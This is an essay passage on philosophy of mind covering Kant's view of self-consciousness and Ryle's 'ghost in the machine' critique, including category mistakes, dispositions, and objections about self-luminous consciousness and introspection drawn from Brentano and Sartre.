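Kant kept the certainty that I exist. He wrote that "I think" already contains "I exist", so no syllogism is needed to connect them. He thought he was correcting Descartes, though Descartes had said the same. He also held that in being conscious that I think, I am aware of something real but not of what it is.

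### Why materialism does not follow either

I cannot learn from self-consciousness whether I am a material or an immaterial substance. In 1787 Kant concluded that neither materialism nor its opposite, which he called spiritualism, can explain how I exist as a thinking subject, so we cannot know from self-consciousness whether the soul could exist separately from the body.

Kant also argued against materialism in particular. He held that the "I" in "I think" is single, whereas everything in space has parts, so nothing in space could explain it. This is hard to reconcile with his reply to the Achilles argument, which was that many things acting together might produce one thought. If so, the parts of a brain might do so too.

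In the first edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant held that bodies are only the way unknown things appear to our senses. He suggested that what appears to us as a human body might therefore, in itself, be the thing that thinks. We would then have to stop saying that only souls think and go back to the ordinary view that people do. We cannot know whether this is so, because we know neither the self nor matter as they are in themselves.

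That part of his case depends on a theory of appearances that many philosophers reject. His criticism of the syllogism does not depend on the theory, but without it he has less to say against materialists who do not argue from self-consciousness. A physicalist can agree that nobody could discover she is a living body by reflecting on "I think", and look for evidence elsewhere, such as the effects of anaesthetics and brain injuries on thought.

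## Ryle in 1949: the mind as a category mistake

Kant concluded that a person cannot learn from self-consciousness whether she is an immaterial soul or a living body. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) rejected the choice between the two. He argued that dualists and materialists both misunderstand what sort of word "mind" is, and that correcting this mistake would end their disagreement.

### The official doctrine

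Ryle thought the official doctrine came chiefly from Descartes and that most philosophers, psychologists and religious teachers accepted it with minor reservations. He called it, "with deliberate abusiveness", "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine". In *Rethinking Ryle* (2009), a commentary on Ryle's book, the philosopher Julia Tanney divides the doctrine into claims about what exists, about knowledge and about the meaning of words.

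According to the doctrine, whatever exists is either physical or mental. Bodies are in space, obey mechanical laws and can be observed by anyone, while minds are neither in space nor subject to those laws, and each can be observed only by its owner. Each person therefore has a public history and a private one. If I bang my shin, the blow belongs to the public history and the pain to the private one. The two histories must affect each other, but their interactions belong to neither, and Ryle compared these interactions to shuttlecocks that physiologists and psychologists keep batting back to each other.

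The claim about knowledge is that a person cannot be mistaken about at least some of what is now going on in her mind. She is conscious of it as it happens, and she can also inspect it by introspection, a kind of looking that does not use the eyes. Freud had found evidence that people are driven by impulses they sincerely deny, but believers in the doctrine replied that in normal circumstances a person still knows her own mind directly. She has no such knowledge of other minds; in Ryle's words, "Only our bodies can meet." She sees other bodies move and infers from her own case that there are thoughts and feelings behind the movements, but she can never check, so she cannot even be sure that other minds exist.

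The third claim follows from the other two. If I say that my neighbour is hoping for rain or amused by a joke, my words refer to an episode in his private history, or to his tendency to have such episodes. Only he can confirm what I say.

This doctrine includes both the premise and the conclusion of the argument from certainty. Arnauld and Leibniz had objected to the inference from one to the other, but Ryle attacked the whole doctrine.

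### Looking for the university

A foreigner visits Oxford, and his hosts show him the colleges, libraries, museums, playing fields and offices. He thanks them and asks where the university is. They have to explain that the university is the way everything he has seen is organised, not another institution he has yet to see.

Another foreigner watches his first game of cricket. He learns what the bowlers, batsmen and fielders do, and complains that nobody is left to contribute the famous team spirit. But team spirit is, roughly, the keenness with which the players do their jobs. A fielder who chases the ball keenly is not doing two things, but showing team spirit is still not the same as fielding, because he could have fielded lazily.

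Ryle called these category mistakes. The category, or logical type, of a concept is the set of logically legitimate ways to use it, and a person makes a category mistake when he treats a concept of one type as though it belonged to another. The first foreigner thinks "the university" belongs on the same list as "the Bodleian Library".

The two foreigners do not know how to use the words. Ryle was more interested in people who use a word well until they start to theorise. John Doe can talk sensibly about the Average Taxpayer, but if he thinks of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen, he will wonder why they never meet, and may decide that the Average Taxpayer is a sort of ghost. Ryle thought philosophers had made the same mistake about the mind. They can recognise a careful driver or a witty remark as well as anyone, but when they theorise, they take the care and the wit to be extra events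 that accompany the driving and the remark. Since nobody can see such events, they conclude that the events are invisible.

### Galileo's mechanics and the Protestant conscience

The cogito plays no part in Ryle's account of how the mistake arose. Galileo had shown that a mechanical theory could cover everything in space. Descartes welcomed this as a scientist, but as a religious and moral man he could not accept Hobbes's view that human beings differ from clockwork only in complexity. He reasoned that if words for the mind do not refer to mechanical processes, they must refer to non-mechanical ones.

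Ryle called Descartes' account of the mind a "para-mechanical hypothesis". Descartes kept the framework of mechanics, with its things, states, causes and effects, and described the mind by negating what he said of bodies. On this view, minds are not in space, do not move and cannot be observed by other people. Ryle wrote that they are not bits of clockwork but "just bits of not-clockwork". He thought two old problems revealed the framework: how such a mind could move a body, and how anyone could be free if the mind is a second machine with its own laws.

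Religion supplied other parts of the doctrine. Protestants had taught that a person's conscience is private, which philosophers turned into the privacy of consciousness, and the fear of predestination became a fear of determinism. Ryle also allowed that the doctrine had done some good in its day by partly replacing an older habit of describing the mind as a political state, in which some faculties give orders and others obey or rebel.

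Ryle's account of how the mistake arose concerns Descartes's motives. Descartes may well have wanted to exempt the soul from the laws of mechanics, but his arguments for dualism could be sound regardless.

### Two items on one list

Ryle's test for a difference of category is whether two terms can properly be joined with "and". A shopper may say she bought a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, but she may not list the pair as a third purchase. The joke "She came home in a flood of tears and a sedan-chair" works by joining phrases from different categories. Ryle thought that "there exist both minds and bodies" is absurd for the same reason.

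Ryle accepted both that there are minds and that there are bodies. He wrote that mental processes occur, and gave doing long division and making a joke as examples. But he held that "there are" has different senses in the two statements, as "rising" does when we say that the tide is rising, that hopes are rising and that the average age of death is rising.

Ryle's objection applies to materialism as well as dualism. A materialist who reduces the mind to the body and an idealist who reduces the body to the mind both assume that either minds or bodies exist, but not both. Ryle compared this to asking whether a shopper bought a left-hand and a right-hand glove *or* a pair of gloves. He would have rejected both the conclusion that a toothache is a non-physical state and the usual materialist reply that it is a state of the brain.

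The jokes about the gloves and the sedan-chair depend on different faults. The shopper has counted the same goods twice, but gloves and pairs of gloves exist in the same ordinary sense. If minds and bodies are like that, the mind is nothing over and above the body, and a physicalist can agree. The sentence about the sedan-chair goes wrong because "in" has two meanings. Ryle needs the sedan-chair model for his claim about "exist", but "there are minds and there are bodies" does not sound like a joke to most people. A dualist will say that minds and bodies are like the left-hand glove and the right-hand glove, two things that go together.

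Ryle's comparisons explain the charge of a category mistake but do not prove it, and he did not claim that they did. He said that he had "yet to prove" the mistake and would do so by showing that absurd consequences follow from the official doctrine.

In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett remarks that people outside philosophy have heard so much about category mistakes that they assume Ryle must have identified a general fallacy and proved that it is one, to which he responds, "If only". MIT's notes for students on *Descartes' myth*, Ryle's opening chapter, say that it is not completely clear what his examples have in common.

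Philosophers still disagree about whether the notion of a category mistake is usable. In the annotated bibliography *Gilbert Ryle*, Dougherty reports three recent views. Jonathan Dancy thinks we should not rely on the notion until someone gives a satisfactory account of it. Hans-Johann Glock thinks we can do without a general account and draw illuminating distinctions case by case. Jonah Goldwater proposes a general logical form for category mistakes and argues that Ryle's case against dualism does not depend on any positive theory of the mind.

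### The broken-backed argument

The most important of the absurd consequences concerns how we could ever have come to use words for the mind. Ryle called the whole train of thought that leads to the official doctrine "broken-backed", because it starts from an ability that the doctrine makes impossible. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. People can tell rational remarks from irrational ones, and purposive behaviour from automatic behaviour.
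2. According to the official doctrine, the difference lies in the hidden, immaterial causes of what people say and do.
3. Nobody can observe such causes in anyone else.
4. So, if the doctrine were true, nobody could tell whether another person's remarks were rational.
5. But people can tell, so the doctrine is false.

Ryle argues that if the doctrine were true, we could not distinguish a man from a robot. For all we knew, the people we class as lunatics might have perfectly rational inner lives and differ from others only in their behaviour. Nobody could safely claim to be sane, since they could not compare their own mental performance with other people's. Yet Descartes asked how people differ from machines only because he and everyone else could already tell them apart. He then looked for a hidden cause of the difference, when he should have asked what criteria people used to recognise it.

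A defender of the doctrine could reply that a word may refer to something other than the evidence we use to apply it. Doctors diagnosed measles from the rash long before anyone knew of the virus that causes it. Similarly, I might learn to call people sad when they weep, but use the word to refer to a feeling behind the tears.

But researchers could eventually look for the virus in people with the rash, whereas on the official doctrine nobody can ever look for the feeling in anyone else. I could only infer other people's feelings from my own case, where I know both the feeling and the tears. Ryle compared this to inferring how every railway signal-box works after looking inside one. The inference about people is even weaker, because signals look and move alike, while people's appearance and behaviour differ widely.

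Tanney thinks Ryle's argument also counts against theories on which mental words refer to hidden physical causes. If "she believes it is raining" were a claim about brain processes, most of us would only be guessing when we said it. She expects the reply that such theories concern what the words refer to, not how we apply them. She answers that a theory of belief has to keep some connection with our ordinary grounds for saying that people believe things. That seems right, but a theory of hidden causes can keep such a connection, as the theory of the measles virus did with the rash by which people recognized the disease. Ryle's argument is much stronger against causes that nobody else could ever detect than against causes that most people happen not to have seen.

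The argument shows that words such as "rational", "careful" and "witty" cannot get their whole meaning from episodes that only one person can observe, but not that there are no such episodes. A child may learn the word "toothache" from adults who see her holding her jaw, and still feel something they do not.

### One performance, not two

Ryle also argued that intelligent action does not consist of a visible performance and a hidden one. Many philosophers had supposed that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then following it. On this view, a chess player runs over the maxims of the game in his head before he moves. Ryle pointed out that people can consider rules well or badly. The player has to pick, from thousands of maxims, one that suits the position. If picking it intelligently required him to consider another rule first, picking that rule would require yet another,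 and he would never move a piece. So some intelligent acts need no earlier act of thinking to be intelligent.

Ryle used the example of a clown to explain what makes an action intelligent. The clown trips and tumbles just as a clumsy man does, but on purpose, after much rehearsal and where the children can see him. The audience admires what it sees, not a second performance in his head. It also sees that the fall is an exercise of skill, though a camera could not record the skill separately. Ryle's explanation was that the skill is a *disposition*, not an event, visible or invisible.

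To call a glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if struck. A glass can be brittle without ever breaking. Ryle thought that much of what we say about minds works like this, although people's dispositions are rarely so simple. Brittleness has one typical outcome, whereas Jane Austen had to show her heroine's pride in *Pride and Prejudice* through actions, words, thoughts and feelings in a great many situations.

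Belief is similar. A skater may assure everyone, himself included, that the ice will hold, but if he keeps to the edge of the pond and calls his children away from the middle, he doubts it. We find out whether a soldier hit the bull's-eye by luck or by skill by looking at his other shots, his past record and the advice he gives his neighbour. We do not need to know what went through his mind as he fired, and he might need the same evidence himself to tell whether it was luck.

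Dennett illustrates the approach with a man whose bank tells him he is overdrawn. The man concludes that the bank must be keeping "anti-cash" in a box with his name on it, and wonders how the staff stop the anti-cash from touching the real cash. But his balance consists in what the bank will do, such as which payments it will honour and what it will charge him, rather than in any stored substance. He can understand this completely without knowing how the bank keeps its records. Dennett adds that a bank can spell out its commitments in full, whereas Ryle never tried to do the same for vanity or wit.

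Ryle described some mental words, such as "careful," as referring partly to a disposition and partly to an event. A careful driver has not foreseen a runaway donkey, but he is ready for one, and his readiness shows in how he handles the controls even on an empty road.

Ryle's sharp contrast between dispositions and events is open to question. According to Dougherty, William Alston argued in 1971 that showing something to be a disposition does not rule out that it is also an occurrence. If so, Ryle may be right that to be in a certain mood is to be liable to snap at people, but the mood could still also be something going on in the person.

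### Was Ryle a behaviourist?

On the last pages of the book, Ryle predicted that readers would "undoubtedly, and harmlessly" stigmatise it as behaviourist, and readers did apply the label. The Spectator's 1950 review quoted the sentence but noted that Ryle was not concerned with behaviourism as a technique in psychology. U. T. Place, in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, thinks the closing chapter makes Ryle's sympathies clear.

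Behaviourism, as philosophers usually understand it, is a theory of meaning. Some members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists active between the wars, held that "Paul has a toothache" is shorthand for the physical statements we would use to check it. On the standard interpretation, Ryle held a softer version, in which any statement about a mind can be translated into statements about what the person would do in various circumstances. Critics object that no such translation works. A man who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if he wants to stay dry, and wanting is another state of mind.

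Tanney argues that this objection misses Ryle because he never offered translations. Her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Gilbert Ryle*, draws on his comparison of a statement about a disposition to a season ticket. "John knows French" entitles us to expect him to follow what he reads in *Le Monde* and cope with a telephone call in French. We do not take the statement back if he fails to respond when asleep, drunk or in a panic, or if he cannot follow a highly technical treatise. No finite list could replace the statement, and Ryle thought its vagueness did not make it less useful.

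Her other evidence is that Ryle's lists of what people do include imagining things, working out sums in silence and having "Rule Britannia" running in one's head, as well as movements that others can see. He accepted that nobody else can hear the tune. A boy who does a sum silently keeps it secret, but Ryle thought this changes his thinking no more than invisible ink changes a writer's prose.

Thomas Bestor and Gabrielle Jackson reach a similar conclusion by another route. Dougherty reports that they take Ryle to be saying that words for the mind work like adverbs, describing how a person acts just as "keenly" describes how the fielder runs. This reading fits the example of the clown well, and it would explain why Ryle does not count a person's mind and her behaviour as two things.

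Tanney is right that Ryle did not offer definitions in terms of behaviour. It is less clear whether he left enough room for private experience. He allowed for tunes in the head, but he also wrote that the supposed hidden processes are "themselves mythical". J. L. Austin, his colleague at Oxford, complained in a 1950 review that Ryle had persuaded himself that private episodes "simply do not occur at all", when he needed to show only that they are not the mysterious causes of what we do. Dennett, who quotes the complaint, says that Ryle never disagreed with it. A. J. Ayer concluded in 1970 that Ryle had restricted the ghost's movements but not got rid of it.

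### Did Descartes hold the official doctrine?

In *Descartes' Dualism* (1996), Gordon Baker and Katherine Morris argue that Descartes was not a "Cartesian Dualist". They call the belief that he was one the Cartesian Legend, "a myth about a myth". The dualism they say he did not hold is close to Ryle's official doctrine, and consists of an inner world of conscious states, an infallible faculty for observing them, and a body that is mere clockwork.

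Baker and Morris think Descartes drew the line between reason and animal life, not between consciousness and mechanism. Part of their evidence is that when he denied that animals think, he explained that he was speaking "of thought, and not of life or sensation", and he described animals as expressing anger, fear and hunger. They infer that he counted feeling, in one sense of the word, as something that bodies do. Both animals and people feel hunger in this sense. The mind contributes only judgements, such as that one's stomach is empty. So when Descartes included "sensations" among a person's thoughts, he meant judgements about the body, not private objects observed within the mind.

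Nadler (1997), reviewing the book, found this interpretation compelling in many respects, but thought it left Descartes with an austere conception of the mind, like that of Mr Spock in *Star Trek*. He complained that Baker and Morris casually dismissed the reasonable question of what has become of how experiences feel. They replied that they had enriched the body as much as they had impoverished the mind, and that the question depends on modern assumptions Descartes did not share.

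Baker and Morris also deny that Descartes believed mind and body act on each other in the full sense. On their reading, Descartes held that God has arranged for a movement in the brain to be the occasion for the mind to produce a sensation in itself, and for an act of will to be the occasion for a bodily movement. Nadler was more sympathetic to the first half of this than to the second. He argued that for Descartes a body is passive and cannot set itself in motion, so when I decide to raise my arm, my mind must move it. Baker and Morris answered that Descartes would never have called a cat stalking a mouse passive.

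The passage about the pilot, who notices damage to his ship without feeling pain, is difficult for Baker and Morris's account. Descartes was contrasting pain with a mere judgement that the body is damaged, and the contrast would disappear if pain as a state of the mind were just such a judgement. But Baker and Morris do not claim to have proved their interpretation. They compare reading Descartes to looking at the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, and they want to show that the familiar reading is not the only one or the most natural.

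The same passage is awkward for Ryle, because Descartes denied there that the mind is in the body as a pilot is in a ship, a picture that closely resembles the ghost in a machine. Descartes also thought that people easily go wrong about their sensations by reading into them more than they contain, so he did not believe that introspection is infallible. Still, Ryle was exaggerating views that Descartes did hold, namely that mind and body are two substances and that he could be certain of his thoughts while doubting that any body exists.

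Even if Ryle was wrong about who held the doctrine historically, his arguments against it would still apply, since other people might hold it. It is hard to say who, because, as Dennett points out, Ryle mentioned no thinker who was alive in 1949.

### Whether the charge reaches a toothache

Most of Ryle's convincing examples concern intelligence, skill and character, and a toothache resembles none of these. Driving carefully is driving in a certain manner, but having a toothache is not a manner of doing anything. A glass can be brittle without ever breaking, and a man can be proud while he is asleep, but an ache exists only while it is happening. A toothache does bring dispositions, such as a tendency to groan or call the dentist, but the sufferer would ordinarily say that she has these tendencies *because* her tooth aches.

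Tanney concedes that something like the official picture is correct for episodes such as dreaming or humming a tune in one's head. They happen, and the person who has them is normally the authority on what they are like. In her view, believers in the official doctrine go wrong by taking these episodes as the model for everything mental, including beliefs, motives and traits of character.

That defence of Ryle limits what he achieved against dualism. He gave good reasons not to treat vanity or knowledge of French like an ache. But the argument from certainty does not depend on every mental state being like an ache. If a single ache is non-physical in a sense that no physicalist could accept, physicalism is false, even if Ryle is right about vanity and knowledge of French.

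Ryle said at both the beginning and the end of his chapter on sensation that he was unhappy with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought he had conceded too much by going along with the official story that seeing and hearing involve having sensations. He corrected this in a 1956 paper that distinguished two ordinary uses of "feel". We feel pains, tickles and nausea, and we also feel that a surface is rough or that a car is starting to skid. The second kind of feeling is a way of finding things out, so a racing driver can be better at it than other people, and anyone can get it wrong through carelessness. Seeing a cat requires neither kind, since nothing in the eye has to hurt or tickle and we do not feel the cat with our eyes. Ryle concluded that the "sense-impressions" philosophers place between the cat and the person who sees it are a theorist's invention.

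This removes one supposed class of inner objects, the private colours and sounds thought to come between people and the world. It does not remove pains, which belong to the first kind of feeling. Ryle held that feeling a pain is not a skill that training could improve, and that a person cannot be wrong about a pain through carelessness, as the driver can be about the skid. He therefore comes close to granting the woman her certainty about the ache, but his view does not settle what an ache is.

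## Ryle on consciousness, introspection and the word "I"

A dualist can answer the charge that the private mind is a myth by saying that she is directly aware of her thoughts and feelings, so they must exist regardless of any argument about categories. Ryle expected this reply and devoted much of chapter VI of *The Concept of Mind*, "Self-Knowledge", to it. He rejected the argument that mental events are real because consciousness gives "direct and unimpeachable testimony to their existence".

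Ryle accepted that people know a good deal about themselves, but he denied that they learn it in either of two special ways, consciousness and introspection. Consciousness was supposed to be a constant awareness of whatever is happening in one's own mind, and introspection a deliberate look inward that people take only from time to time. Philosophers had described both as free from error. If neither exists as they described it, the argument from certainty loses the usual support for its first premise.

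### Minds that light themselves up

Ryle attacked a theory of consciousness on which all mental events are self-intimating, meaning that if I hope, regret or feel a pain, I must know that I do. Even if I dream that I see a dragon, I must know about the dragon-seeing, though I may not know that I am dreaming. On this theory, the knowledge does not come from a second act of attention. Ryle compared the supposed process to the glow of tropical seawater, which is visible by its own light.

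Ryle thought philosophers had borrowed the picture from optics, and he called the theory "a piece of para-optics". Galileo's science dealt largely with things we see by light, so those who believed in a second, mental world wanted something to play the part of light there. Locke called the mind's inspection of its own operations "reflexion", a word he took from mirrors.

Dennett thinks Ryle left his targets anonymous on purpose, because he was criticizing mistakes that lie just below the surface of reflective thought, which few people avoid even though everybody scoffs at them. But at least one philosopher explicitly held something close to the theory. Franz Brentano (1838–1917), the German philosopher whose work led to phenomenology, maintained that everything mental is conscious. Ryle knew the tradition well, and Dougherty notes that he regularly lectured on phenomenology at Oxford.

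In everyday speech, being "conscious" of a sensation can simply mean heeding it. A walker in a heated argument may be unconscious, in this sense, of the sensations in his blistered heel. Ryle added that someone who does heed a sensation can still be wrong about its cause and location, and that a hypochondriac can even be wrong about whether it is real or imagined.

The walker's heel, like the filmgoer's unnoticed ache, seems to be a counterexample to self-intimation. A defender could say that the heel does not hurt until the walker notices it, but would then have to explain why fairly sharp sensations can go almost unnoticed when a person is attending to something else.

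### The objections to self-luminous consciousness

Ryle's "radical objection" was that no events light themselves up in a second world, because there is no second world. This plainly begs the question against a dualist. Ryle saw this and gave four further objections meant to work even for someone who still believed in the ghost.

Ryle began with an argument he described as merely persuasive. People support what they say by appealing to what they have seen, heard or remembered. If you ask me whether I really smell onions, I do not reply that I am vividly conscious of smelling them. Yet if the theory were true, that consciousness ought to be my final appeal.

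Ryle's objection that nobody appeals to consciousness to support a claim is fair to the dualist, but it is weak. If you ask whether my tooth really hurts, I may well answer "Of course it does, I can feel it", which is close to such an appeal. People may also leave consciousness unmentioned because nobody disputes it, just as I seldom support a claim about what is on the table by mentioning that the light was on.

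Ryle next objected to how the theory uses the verb "know". He said that to know is to know *that* something is so, for instance that a rumble is thunder, and that it is nonsense to speak of knowing "this clap of thunder or that twinge of pain". This is too strict as a rule about the English verb, since people know their neighbours and the streets they grew up in. Russell had also argued in 1912 that we know our own sensations in a similar way, by acquaintance.

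A better point about recognition lies beneath the grammatical one. Good light helps me to see a cheese-rind, but I may still not recognise it as one, and a second torch will not help. Similarly, if my mental events glowed, I might notice them without recognising what they were. The first premise of the state version is that I am certain *that this pain is occurring*. To be certain of that, I have to recognise the episode as a pain, and its mere presence does not guarantee that I recognise it correctly. A dualist can accept this without giving up anything about the nature of pain, so the objection does not beg the question. It does not affect the more cautious premise that *something* is going on in me.

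People also often misjudge their own mental states. Ryle noted that people deceive themselves about their motives, sincerely deny being irritated, and think they know things that are false. They are surprised when a clock stops, though they suppose they had not been aware of its ticking. He argued that such mistakes would be logically impossible if consciousness worked as the theory describes.

These examples refute the claim that a person cannot be wrong about *anything* mental, and they assume nothing that a dualist has to deny. But most of them are not about conscious states in the relevant sense. Whether I know that the shop is shut depends on whether it is shut. Motives, on Ryle's own account, are tendencies that appear over time, so a person could believe that her knowledge of her aches was infallible and still admit that she was often wrong about her motives.

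Ryle's cases of mistaken feelings are closer, but they have the same limitation. In chapter IV, Ryle described a wounded soldier who complains of a rheumatic twinge in a leg he has lost, and whose pain does not come from rheumatism. Someone else may mistake a twinge of fear for one of remorse. Ryle explained that calling a twinge rheumatic or remorseful applies a hypothesis about its cause. The soldier is wrong about the leg and the rheumatism, but the twinge is real. In the same chapter, Ryle conceded that nobody could sensibly report a tickle and then add that perhaps there was none, which is nearly all the certainty the argument needs.

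His last objection was a regress:

1. Whatever happens in my mind, I am aware of it as it happens.
2. My awareness is itself something that happens in my mind.
3. So I am also aware of being aware, and aware of that, and so on without end.

In Ryle's example, I infer that each angle of a triangle is 60 degrees because its sides are equal. My awareness of making this inference is about the inference rather than the triangle, and I would express it differently, perhaps as "Here I am, deducing something about a triangle". It then makes sense to ask whether I am aware of that awareness too. Either every thought is wrapped in infinitely many "onion-skins" of consciousness, or there is an outermost skin of which I am not conscious. If there is an outermost skin, some of what goes on in a mind is not conscious, so being conscious cannot be part of the definition of "mental".

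Of the four objections, this is the best one against the theory as a whole, and it doesn't depend on physicalism. But a dualist can give up line 1. The woman with the toothache may be certain of her ache without being aware that she is aware of it, and she needs only one ache to make the state version of the argument.

### Awareness that belongs to the experience

She might not have to give up even that much. Brentano had met the same regress 75 years before Ryle. Textor's *Brentano on Consciousness* starts from the question of how hearing a tone relates to being aware of hearing it. In an 1867 book on Aristotle's psychology, Brentano had answered that we perceive our own perceptions through an inner sense. But the inner sense would need a further sense to make its own workings conscious, unless some mental acts are unconscious, which Brentano did not accept.

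Brentano proposed in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) that a single mental act has two objects. When I hear a tone, the tone is the primary object of my hearing, and the hearing itself is the secondary object, so I don't need a second act to be aware of the hearing.

Similarly, if I write a letter that says "I am writing to tell you that the train is late", the letter is about both the train and its own writing. I do not need to send a second letter about the first. Ryle was right that an awareness of inferring and an inference about a triangle have different subjects, but he also had to assume that one act cannot have both subjects.

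In *Consciousness and Intentionality in Anton Marty's Lecture on Descriptive Psychology*, Fisette discusses the objection that Brentano's theory leads to its own infinite regress. One can press it by asking whether my hearing, if it includes an awareness of itself, must also include an awareness of that awareness. Brentano's defender can answer that the awareness covers the whole act, including itself, just as "I am writing" in a letter refers to the writing of the whole letter, including those three words. The act then doesn't need a separate part for each layer of awareness.

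Scholars dispute how literally Brentano meant "object". Antonelli (2021), in *Consciousness and Intentionality in Franz Brentano*, opposes the increasingly common reading of Brentano on which a mental state is conscious because it represents itself. He thinks this reading overlooks the ancient and medieval origins of Brentano's concept of an object, and how secondary and elusive Brentano considered inner perception.

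The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre (1905–1980) dropped the second object. In a passage of *Being and Nothingness* (1943) that Ferraro quotes, a man counts his cigarettes and finds that he has a dozen. His attention is on the cigarettes, but if someone asks what he is doing, he replies at once, "I am counting". Sartre inferred that the man had been conscious of counting without making the counting an object to look at. Deutscher explains that for Sartre the consciousness "of" a conscious state is that state. Reflection, in which a person turns his attention on himself, comes later and depends on this earlier self-awareness, which Sartre called the "pre-reflective cogito" and described as "the condition of the Cartesian Cogito".

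Closer To Truth's *Sartre’s Pre-Reflective Consciousness as For-Itself* connects this idea with a present-day case against higher-order theories, according to which a mental state becomes conscious only when another state represents it.

The idea that consciousness is self-luminous (*svayamprakāśatva*) is also much older than Brentano. The Indian schools of Mimamsa and Vedanta based their theories of knowledge and reality on it. Mohanty (1970), in *Gilbert Ryle’s Criticisms of the Concept of Consciousness*, approaches Ryle from this tradition. He thinks Ryle was right to make self-luminousness his main target, since it is among the most important things philosophers have meant by consciousness, but finds the arguments "a curious mixture of insight and misunderstanding".

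If Brentano or Sartre is right, the regress counts only against theories on which each awareness needs a separate awareness to make it conscious. But this does not restore infallibility. Even if the toothache includes an awareness of itself, the woman still has to judge whether it is throbbing or steady, and Ryle's point about the cheese-rind applies to that judgement.

### The case against looking inward

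Believers in introspection described it as similar to listening to a flute or savouring a wine, except that its object is private and it uses no bodily organ. According to the bolder theories, it also can't be impaired in the way that deafness impairs hearing or colour-blindness impairs sight. Ryle again offered objections that someone who believed in ghostly events could accept.

One of Ryle's objections to introspection is about attention. If I resolve to get up early and introspect my resolving, I have to attend to two things at once, the plan and my adoption of it. Ryle noticed that many people who are sure they introspect become less sure when they realise this. He admitted that it might not rule out introspection, since a driver can attend to the road and to a conversation. But everyone has some limit. If I can manage at most three acts of attention at once, an introspection that already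 uses all three cannot itself be introspected. I must learn of it in some other way, which leaves open whether I ever needed introspection.

A defender could say that I learn of an experience by being conscious of it, not by introspecting. Ryle replied that this only replaces one doubtful form of access with another. But if awareness is part of the experience, as Brentano and Sartre thought, the replacement is reasonable, because no second act of attention is needed.

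Ryle also pointed out that introspectors disagree. Early psychologists treated introspection as their main source of facts about the mind, and were embarrassed when their reports conflicted. They accused one another, often justly, of finding exactly what their theories had led them to expect. Philosophers still argued over whether people perform "volitions", inner acts of will that come before bodily movements. Ryle argued that if people could observe volitions by introspection, this question should be no harder to settle than whether the larder smells of onions.

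Ryle's comparison is good, but it proves less than he wanted. Two people may disagree about whether a wine tastes of oak, though both are tasting it and neither doubts that it has a taste. Their disagreement shows that tasting is fallible, or that they apply "oak" differently. Disagreement about volitions similarly counts against infallible introspection, particularly when the question is how to classify what one finds. It does not show that there is no introspection, or that anyone is wrong about having a toothache. Psychologists have since tested introspective reports by experiment.

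Ryle credited Hume with the objection that some states of mind cannot be inspected calmly while they last. A person in a panic or a fury is too agitated to examine it, and by the time she is calm enough, it has gone. The same is true of helpless laughter. We learn about these states afterwards, yet we know no less about panic than about other states of mind. Ryle suggested that if looking back is enough to tell us about panic, it might be enough for every other state of mind too.

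It might, but panic and fury are special cases because they are incompatible with calm. The woman with the toothache can lie still and calmly attend to her tooth while it goes on hurting, and her attention may even make the pain worse. So what is true of panic and fury gives her no reason to think that she knows her ache only by remembering it.

### Catching oneself and being ready

Ryle's own account begins with memory. He took talk of "catching" ourselves daydreaming literally, because he thought we catch things that have already started. I catch myself humming a tune only after I have hummed a few notes. I catch myself scratching in the same way, so there is nothing ghostly about what I catch. Ryle called this noticing after the fact "retrospection".

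I can recall only things in my own life story. I remember hearing the thunder, not just the thunder, and I cannot in this sense catch *you* swearing. But the story includes the sums I did on the blotter as well as those I did in my head. Retrospection can also go wrong, because memories fade and people add to them. Even a perfect memory may not settle whether yesterday's twinge was compassion or guilt.

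Retrospection cannot be the whole account, since people ordinarily know what they are doing while they do it. Ryle begins his explanation with a case where this knowledge is missing. A man doing a crossword suddenly sees the answer to an anagram and is surprised, because he was not aware of having shuffled the letters. Usually we are not surprised by what we find ourselves doing. Repeated realizations of what we are doing are a poor explanation for this, because we recall no such realizations, and if they occurred, we could ask whether we had known about them too.

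Ryle compared knowing what one is doing with expecting rain. A gardener who expects rain all afternoon does not keep telling himself that it will rain. He leaves the watering-can in the shed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings. If asked, he says that it is going to rain, but this answer is only one of the things he is prepared to do. Similarly, a man working through an argument keeps his attention on the argument, and he knows what he is doing because he has kept track of his place, is ready for the next step and can answer if someone interrupts him.

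In chapter V, Ryle explained how a person can answer questions about himself without having studied himself by comparing him to a football referee. A referee's job is to give rulings, not reports, but if he knows when to blow for offside, he can also tell a journalist that a player was offside without investigating his own rulings. Similarly, people learn to coach and correct themselves as they work, and they need "not research, but re-wording" when they turn from instructing themselves to informing others.

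This gives Ryle an alternative explanation of Sartre's example of the man counting cigarettes. On this account, the man replies "I am counting" at once because he has been counting carefully and has kept his place. It is hard to choose between the two explanations when the activity, like counting, has steps to keep track of.

An ache has no steps, so the woman with the toothache is not working through it or preparing for its next stage. She is ready to say that it hurts, but it seems natural to explain this readiness by her feeling the pain. Ryle's account of knowing what one is doing helps us understand action much more than feeling, which is where the argument from certainty begins.

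### How I find out about you and about me

Much of what people want to know about themselves, such as whether they are lazy or really understood a lecture, is not about a passing feeling. Ryle claimed that people answer such questions about themselves in much the same way as they answer them about others.

Suppose you tell me that you understood an argument perfectly. I could test this by asking you to put it in your own words, translate it into French, invent examples or answer objections. I would accept the same tests of whether *I* had understood it. You may have felt a click of comprehension, but if you cannot paraphrase or illustrate the argument, you will withdraw your claim. Someone who passes every test understood the argument even if they felt no click. When I test myself, I am likely to paraphrase silently and judge myself less strictly.

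Ryle argues that people learn of their own laziness or conceit in much the same way as they learn of other people's. A tutor learns that a pupil is lazy by following his work, noticing his excuses and comparing him with others. A tutor judging his own laziness has more evidence, because he is always present when the excuses are made, but he weighs it less well because he is judging himself. An ordinary observer needs only a few sneers and boasts to see that a man is conceited, but the man himself needs more. The differences between self-knowledge and knowledge of others are therefore differences of degree, and they do not all favour self-knowledge.

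Ryle considered whether everybody might be shamming, so that nobody could know anyone's mind from their behaviour. He replied that to sham contrition is to act as contrite people do, and that neither the hypocrite nor his victims could understand the act unless people could often recognise real contrition. We may fail to catch a skilful hypocrite, but we know what would expose him, such as his reaction to learning that the cause he professes to support required half his fortune.

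Ryle is convincing about understanding, skill and character. Few people would say that they discovered their own laziness by a special inner light.

 Few people would say that they discovered their own laziness by a special inner light.

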